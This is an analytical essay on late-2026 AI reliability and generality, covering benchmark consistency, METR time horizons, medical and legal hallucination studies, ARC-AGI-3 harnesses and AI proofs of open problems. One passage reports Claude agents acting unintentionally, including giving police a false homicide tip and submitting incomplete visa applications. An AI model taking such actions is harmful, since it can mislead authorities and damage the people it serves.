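|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of five tries right | 99.999% | 90% |
| All five tries right | 59% | 90% |

We can't tell these models apart by asking each question once, but they need different remedies. If we ask the erratic model each question five times and take the majority answer, its accuracy rises to about 99%. Voting doesn't help the consistent model, but its failures are predictable, so once we know which questions it gets wrong, we can give them to somebody else.

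Repeating a question doesn't test whether a model can handle small changes to it. A model might answer correctly a hundred times in a row and then get the question wrong when somebody renames the people in it.

The relevant measure of reliability depends on the job. A mathematician with a proof checker needs the model to succeed only once, since the checker rejects incorrect proofs, but a pharmacist who uses a model to check doses needs it to be right every time.

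### Easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied all four measures to questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. Questions in a family test the same skill but differ in the names, the order of clauses or the picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

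If c is the number of correct answers out of six, the scores are:

- Average accuracy: c/6
- Chance that at least one of four tries is right: 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4)
- Chance that all four tries are right: C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)
- Family score: the chances of four right answers out of four for the family's four questions, multiplied together

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so C(6, 4) is 15. It is 0 when b is larger than a. With these formulas, a single wrong answer can lower the result sharply. If a model gets a question right in five of six tries, any four of those tries are certain to include a right answer, but the chance that all four are right is only 5/15, or one in three.

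| Model | Average accuracy | At least one of four | All four | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their family scores averaged only 86%.

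GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost identical, so it closely resembles the imaginary model that always fails the same questions. It fails about a dozen questions, scattered over about ten families, and asking them again rarely helps. GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model, is much more erratic.

An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Models misjudged where something was or which way it pointed, or miscounted objects, often by one. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family score rose by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3 in vision.

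In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Marcus would expect this from a system that relies on its training examples. But these are a small share of the errors, and the best models now rarely make errors.

Four people answered one question from each family, without calculators, and were right 91% of the time, compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 98% across the whole test. The comparison favours the people, because Kelly and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than three of the four got right and kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

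Nobody asked the people each question repeatedly, so they have no family score, but we can work out its limits if we assume that all four questions in a family are equally hard for people. If every answer had an independent 91% chance of being right, a person would give the required 16 correct answers about 21% of the time. If people who got one question right always got the whole family right, the score would be 91%, the highest it could be. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92%, is therefore about as consistent on these questions as an average person could be.

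That counts against the claim that even the best models are less reliable than people on simple questions. But people and models are weak at different tasks. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people did well. We're used to checking for the mistakes people make, so a system that can prove theorems but miscounts objects would be harder to supervise.

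### When errors compound

Small error rates matter more in long tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi, than in one-step questions, because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Yann LeCun has used this kind of arithmetic to argue that LLMs can't be trusted with long answers.

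But most mistakes don't ruin the job. Programmers often make mistakes and still produce working software, because they fix the code when a test fails. If the agent in the example catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step and its chance of finishing rises to 90%.

The checks have to be good, however. If the agent also wrongly changes 1% of the steps it had right, its chance of finishing falls to 33%, slightly worse than with no checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites evidence that asking models to reconsider can spoil correct answers. It also describes experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely in models that didn't reason before answering. The model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned first.

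Some mistakes can't be repaired afterwards, even if an AI agent quickly notices them and apologizes. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic report on unintended actions by its Claude agents, which included giving the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitting incomplete visa applications on a government website.

### Time horizons

How far agents get before something goes wrong is a question for measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual method:

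1. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time that people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

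An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h minutes, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

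P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 |

The figures for Claude come from *The Ineliminable Anchor*, and the others from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude comes close to the prediction, but o3 and GPT-5 fall well short of it. Most of the models in METR's original paper also fell well short. In that paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Some of the difference may come from the method, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting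 in March 2026. Claude's figures date from that month, and the others are older.

Ord has since changed his mind. He now thinks that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*) and that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao replies that the curves can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

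Suppose, for example, that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's failure rate is constant within each group. Its 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The ratio is low because most of the short tasks the agent fails are hard ones, not because it becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

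Repeated runs suggest that an agent's chance of success differs a lot from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that across all of METR's data, all runs of the same task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. So these agents were more predictable than a 50% success rate suggests, and an employer could learn which tasks not to give them.

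Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder when it belongs to a longer task. In four experiments on two smaller models, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain much of the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also become less accurate on individual moves as the Tower of Hanoi grew. Any calculation that assumes a fixed error rate per step will overestimate the reliability of a model like that.

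People's success rates fall more slowly than the models' as tasks get longer. Zhao cites an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted success rates with curves of the form 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, the length at which half of attempts succeed. κ is 1 for a constant failure rate and smaller when success falls off more gradually. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. By this formula, a person with a one-hour horizon would complete about 22% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a model with the same horizon would complete between 1% and 9%. But the person's 80% horizon would be only about three minutes, shorter than the model's. A model with the same 50% horizon as people can therefore do worse than they do on long tasks and better on short ones.

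### The latest horizons

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

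If the headline figure is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's constant-rate model implies an 80% horizon of about 13 hours, and GPT-5's ratio implies about 7. The headline figure doesn't show which estimate is closer, because Ord's model predicts only the ratio between the two horizons, not the size of either.

We also shouldn't take the figure of a week too literally. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's earlier task set had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and the new set adds longer ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,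 while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This also makes the ratios in the table less certain, because all three 80% horizons fall in the range where a task's length hardly affects its difficulty.

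In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus wrote that some of METR's original graph makes sense and some doesn't. The measurements are more useful than that suggests, but they cover tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and agents do worse on messier ones. METR's new report includes work that needs judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

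*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam didn't have METR measurements for the same models and estimated them from a different index, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

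### Two studies of medicine

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, cite a medical example of unreliability. In *The illusion of readiness in health AI* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues stress-tested leading models on medical exam questions. When the researchers removed key inputs, such as the image a question was about, the models often still chose the right answer. Yet trivial changes to the prompt could make them switch answers, and they gave fluent but wrong explanations.

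A model that answers correctly without the image may be making a good guess from the patient's age and symptoms, as a doctor might. But a question the model can answer this way doesn't test whether it can read an X-ray, so a hospital that buys the model for that skill can't rely on the score.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that seems to be evidence against Marcus's case. Its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, rather than choosing from a list of answers. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

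The two studies are compatible. Microsoft compared the average accuracy of MAI-DxO and physicians, while Gu and colleagues tested stability. A system can be more accurate than doctors on average and still change its diagnosis when somebody rewords the notes. To compare stability, researchers would have to give MAI-DxO and the physicians slightly altered versions of the same cases. Doctors can be inconsistent too, so they would not necessarily be more stable.

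The *Science* study is better evidence of what AI can do now, because it is a year newer and its cases unfold step by step, as real ones do. It also undermines any general claim that AI systems are too unreliable to match professionals. However, its harder cases somewhat favor the AI, because a generalist who met such a patient would normally call a specialist.

### Invented facts

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions and on whether a model may decline to answer. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small models on a set of difficult factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%.

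The older model answered slightly more questions correctly, but it also gave false answers nearly three times as often as the newer one, so anyone relying on it would be much worse off. The newer model showed more of the ability Marcus asked for when he said an AGI should know what it can't do. A benchmark that counts only right answers rewards models that lack this ability.

Legal research is a harsher test, because a lawyer may present the answer to a judge. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial research tools that look up real cases before answering, and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real case that didn't support it, so not all of these answers cited invented cases. But lawyers have submitted invented cases too, and by the end of 2025 the researcher Damien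 Charlotin had collected more than 500 court decisions worldwide that dealt with invented material from AI. His list shows that the problem is common, but it can't be used to work out how often a given model causes it, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and got right.

Human authors are less accurate than we might hope. In a 2015 review of studies of medical journals, Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge found that about a quarter of the statements that authors attributed to a source were inaccurate, about 12% seriously so. Kelly and colleagues also asked four people about an event that never happened, and three answered with the name of a real treaty. But people rarely invent an entire court case, complete with a docket number and quotations from the judge. If a case is invented rather than misread, the reader has no judgment to check the claim against and may go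 looking for one.

The measurements of OpenAI's small models and the legal tools predate Astra by a year or more, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it is in the best current models.

### Whether reliability is keeping up

In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested AI agents repeatedly on the same simulated customer service tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but it succeeded eight times out of eight on just under 25% of them. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have done so on only about 2%. The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and unreliable on many others.

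Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues that agents' consistency across runs and stability under small changes had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

Reliability on easy questions is improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra fails to complete 7.6% of the families in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared with 16.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is about two months older. Claude Fable's failures fell from 50% to 26% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Reliability is bound to improve faster than peak ability on this test, because nearly every model can already get at least one answer right in every family.

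METR's horizons allow a fairer comparison, because they had plenty of room to grow. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, nearly the same rate. If the 80% horizon remains five times shorter, it will stay about 2.3 doublings behind. At the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, in about eight months models would succeed four times out of five at tasks they now complete half the time.

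But an 80% success rate is a low standard for a surgeon or a payroll clerk. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, though it expects the trend to be similar. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 35 minutes. If its failures are concentrated in certain kinds of task, as METR's repeated runs suggest, its 99% horizon would be even shorter, unless people learned to recognize those tasks and did them themselves.

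## GPT-6 Astra and learning in unfamiliar environments

Marcus most expects neural networks to fail at unfamiliar tasks, and a system can do so even if it is reliable at familiar work. ARC-AGI-3 tests this directly with 135 small computer games that come without instructions. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted that month's declarations of AGI, scored 99.9%, but only in one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize used.

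### How the games work

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that we should judge a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills, not by the skills it already has. His first two benchmarks used puzzles with coloured grids. The test taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles became too familiar to the models. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

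A game in ARC-AGI-3 goes like this:

1. The player learns that this is a game, that the aim is to win, and which actions are available. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning.
2. The player sees a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours.
3. The player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts.
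4. The player sees the result, and has to work out from a series of such results how the game works and what the goal is.
5. Winning a level leads to a harder one that builds on it. Each game has at least six levels.

The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture wouldn't help. They also checked that random play would almost never win any level after the first. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different from those 25. AI companies' models play 55 of the private games through an online connection, and the scores below come from those 55 unless I say they are from the public games.

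The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as how many levels it wins. For each level:

S = (h / a)²

- a is the number of actions the AI system took to win the level.
- h is the human baseline, the number of actions that a typical successful person took.
- S is 0 if the system doesn't win the level.

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the credit. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15, so one shortcut can't make up for several bad levels. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and gets stuck on the sixth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21, or about 54%.

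Only moves count toward the score, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. ARC Prize calls Astra efficient because it needed little experience of a game, not because it was cheap.

### The people in the comparison

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, usually ten or more on each game. They had never seen the games and had one attempt at each. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it. On this basis, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says "Humans score 100%", which could easily suggest that an ordinary person can finish every game.

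Ordinary people often fail to finish ARC-AGI-3 games. According to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished a public game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

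The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who won it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore did better than the typical successful player and much better than the typical player, but it didn't necessarily beat the best players. Until April 2026 the baseline was the second-best player's count on each level. ARC Prize switched to the median because a single lucky run could set an unreasonably high standard.

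### From below 1% to 99.9%

In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, described the early failures. The models often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and couldn't abandon the idea. This was some of the best evidence Marcus had at the time, because the games were new, people could learn them in a few minutes, and the models fell back on what they had seen in training.

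| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The score for GPT-5.5 comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models.

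Lukas Donkers, who helped to develop the games, told Push to Talk that he didn't expect a big company to solve them with money and computing power. He thought it would take a new paradigm, probably without transformers. A little over five months after the launch, OpenAI came within a tenth of a point of a perfect score with a model that came from its largest training run, according to Axios. Donkers was wrong about who would solve the games, but OpenAI has revealed too little about Astra for outsiders to rule out a new approach.

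### What the adapter changes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move. The model still has a record of its moves and any notes it wrote in its replies, but once this record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold at most 42 frames, and a game can run to hundreds of moves.

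OpenAI's adapter changes two settings. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long it makes a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. OpenAI calls this compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

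| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. This is a little puzzling, because a model that does no private reasoning has none to keep. Either the summaries account for most of the jump, or the setting doesn't switch reasoning off completely. ARC Prize only reports results for the two changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

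Constantin (2026) emphasizes this row in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but the title overstates the harness's role. When OpenAI tried the same two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored 99.9% on harder games. The settings helped both models a great deal but didn't make Sol, the weaker one, good at the games.

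A comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely after the launch. Constantin is right that it is misleading, because the two scores come from different harnesses. A table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists them side by side and mentions Astra's different harness only in a footnote. In the standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

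### Whether the adapter is fair

The adapter lets Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as every human player in San Francisco could. OpenAI didn't devise it for these games. The company uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and recommends them to outside developers.

Before Astra existed, Kamradt had also given Push to Talk a rule for such cases. He said that anything a company builds into its publicly available service counts, as long as it isn't aimed at the benchmark, but help that somebody adds from outside doesn't. Retained reasoning and compaction are part of OpenAI's public service, so they count under this rule. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in the companies' own products.

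ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to win in the standard harness, because the model can write down anything it needs to remember. This argument has some merit. If a nurse going off shift leaves an allergy out of her notes for the next nurse, we blame her and not the hospital's shift system, and Astra's notes to itself were evidently not good enough for many of the games. But a nurse hands over once a shift, while Astra had to do so after every move, and we don't require that of people before calling them intelligent.

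The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, while the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both.

The more a custom harness depends on people's knowledge of the games, the less its score shows about the model. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. In August, Nvidia researchers reportedly got 100% from Claude Opus 5 with their own harness, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), an automated summary of a news report.

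### Astra's notes and programs

ARC Prize also published some of the notes that Astra wrote while playing. Astra had invented a compact shorthand to keep track of objects, rules and plans. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for adjusting two mechanisms in a particular order, with each mechanism named by the number of its colour. Other notes listed which spot on the screen controlled which part, or recorded where the player was, which way it was facing and what it was carrying.

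Notes like these make up a world model, a representation of how an environment works that a system can use to predict and plan. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise.

In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This last program may be the most important, because the models that mistook their game for Pac-Man also had a world model, but a wrong one, and they kept it when the game behaved differently.

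We should be a little careful with these examples, because all the games ARC Prize quotes from are public. Recordings of people playing them have been online since April, so Astra may have seen them in training, but that can't explain its score on the private games. In the trial with code, Astra also had an advantage over the human testers, who didn't even have a notepad.

### ARC Prize's warning

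ARC Prize published Astra's scores with the caution that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and added that it had made clear at the launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. The caution is more credible because ARC Prize had given it before seeing the result. When no major model had reached 1%, Donkers told Push to Talk that a model could saturate the benchmark without being AGI, but that we could be confident AGI hadn't arrived as long as the benchmark remained unsolved.

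Still, the foundation had encouraged people to expect that its test would show when AGI had arrived. Its April report on the human testers opens with "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* took its title from the same idea. Anyone who had read only these could reasonably feel that ARC Prize had raised its standard for AGI after Astra met it.

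The statements are consistent if failing the test rules out AGI but passing it doesn't prove AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, says that the games measure "a very specific part of AGI" and doubts that there will ever be a single test for the whole.

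The result still weakens Marcus's case, because he can no longer use these games to infer that no leading model is AGI. Until September, he could point to ordinary people learning them while every leading model failed.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reports that Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, sees invention as the main remaining gap and that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it. This could make ARC-AGI-4 results harder to interpret. The earlier benchmarks were informative because people with no special training could do what the machines couldn't. Most people never invent a new scientific concept, so a system that failed to do so might be no worse than they are.

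### Older tests of general intelligence

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society compared it with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. Most of the comparison depends on whether anyone has given Astra those tests.

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest to a clear pass. The society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. A newer model can usually do what an older one could, but we shouldn't assume this, because GPT-4.5's success in the imitation game depended heavily on its instructions.

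Other tests on the society's list need a body or a lot of time. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. Astra can't attempt this without a robot, so it has neither passed nor failed. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that people are paid for. Neither could have been completed in a week. Astra also hadn't tried the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage drew up, though Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

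Outright failures are therefore hard to find on the list. Astra's weaker results come from newer benchmarks that have no pass mark, such as AutomationBench, a test of office work on which OpenAI reports a score of 41.4%.

AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with everything that OpenAI's systems have done. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and Astra formalized and verified it. The stronger model matters more to the question of whether *some* system is AGI, but Huang and Brockman were talking about Astra.

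### Marcus's prediction

On the day of the release, Marcus questioned Astra's robustness and predicted trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, but he called this assessment very tentative. He thought Astra would do best in verifiable domains such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. He also complained that OpenAI had explained little about how Astra works, and that enthusiasts had got an early look at it while sceptics hadn't.

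The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't contradict this prediction, because the games are closer to mathematics than to most real work. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a solution, and the game shows when the player has found it. A plumber looking for a leak has none of these advantages. The water keeps running while she thinks, she may damage something she can't repair, and she may never be sure she found the only leak. ARC Prize similarly says that its games lack the open-endedness of the real world.

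Robustness also depends on how Astra became so good at these games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a company could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it. OpenAI says the two settings in its adapter don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's training. If OpenAI did train Astra on similar games, the score would show that Astra can handle one kind of novelty but would be weaker evidence about other kinds.

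Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol varies widely across other tests. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from Sol's 22.4%, a gain nearly as large as the one on the games. But on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. The index may partly measure knowledge that Sol already had, in which case a model that learns better wouldn't score much higher on it.

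The independent tests published since September give Marcus some support. *Humanity's First Exam* tests robustness directly. Astra did clearly worse on it when it had to be right every time, though GPT-6.2 Astra has since made up most of the difference. The models in METR's experiment produced nothing useful when designing new tests of AI, a much more open-ended task than playing these games.

Marcus also has a precedent for his caution. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. Five months later, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 had scored only 3% on the second benchmark, a harder version of the same kind of test. But within a year and a half, Astra scored 95% on that second benchmark, so o3's failure did not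 reflect a lasting limit of language models.

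## What AI proofs of open problems show about generality

By early 2026, AI systems had solved a few of the more than a thousand problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and some people took this as a sign of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues disagreed. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they wrote that the solutions mainly reflected an ability to "rapidly search, recombine, and iterate over existing techniques". They added that some Erdős problems are still open only because few people have worked on them.

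The results since then are much harder to put down to obscurity:

- On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. A flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time.
- On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to several hundred open problems. Its system had found most of them from a single prompt.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out.
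- On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b above c and d, they are ad − bc and ad + bc. There is a short cut for large determinants, and the proofs establish that there is none for permanents.
- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is. The problem asked whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must also keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The answer is no.

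The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch, whereas they could suspect that the famous problems AI solved earlier happened to be easy for it.

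The charge that AI proofs recombine existing mathematics is harder to dismiss. But human proofs are largely recombination too, so what matters is how hard it was to see that the existing ideas belonged together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős's in May, the mathematician Tim Gowers observed that it had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he still thought that no human should get credit for the solution, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

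### How Claude and Alpöge found the proof

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Those zeros control how much the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if Riemann was right, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar hypothesis about curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. His method relies on a simple fact about polynomials. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, if we count a zero that repeats m times as m zeros. Suppose we want to know how many points a curve has, and we can build a polynomial that vanishes m times at every one of them. If there are N points, then N × m can't be more than D, so:

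N ≤ D / m

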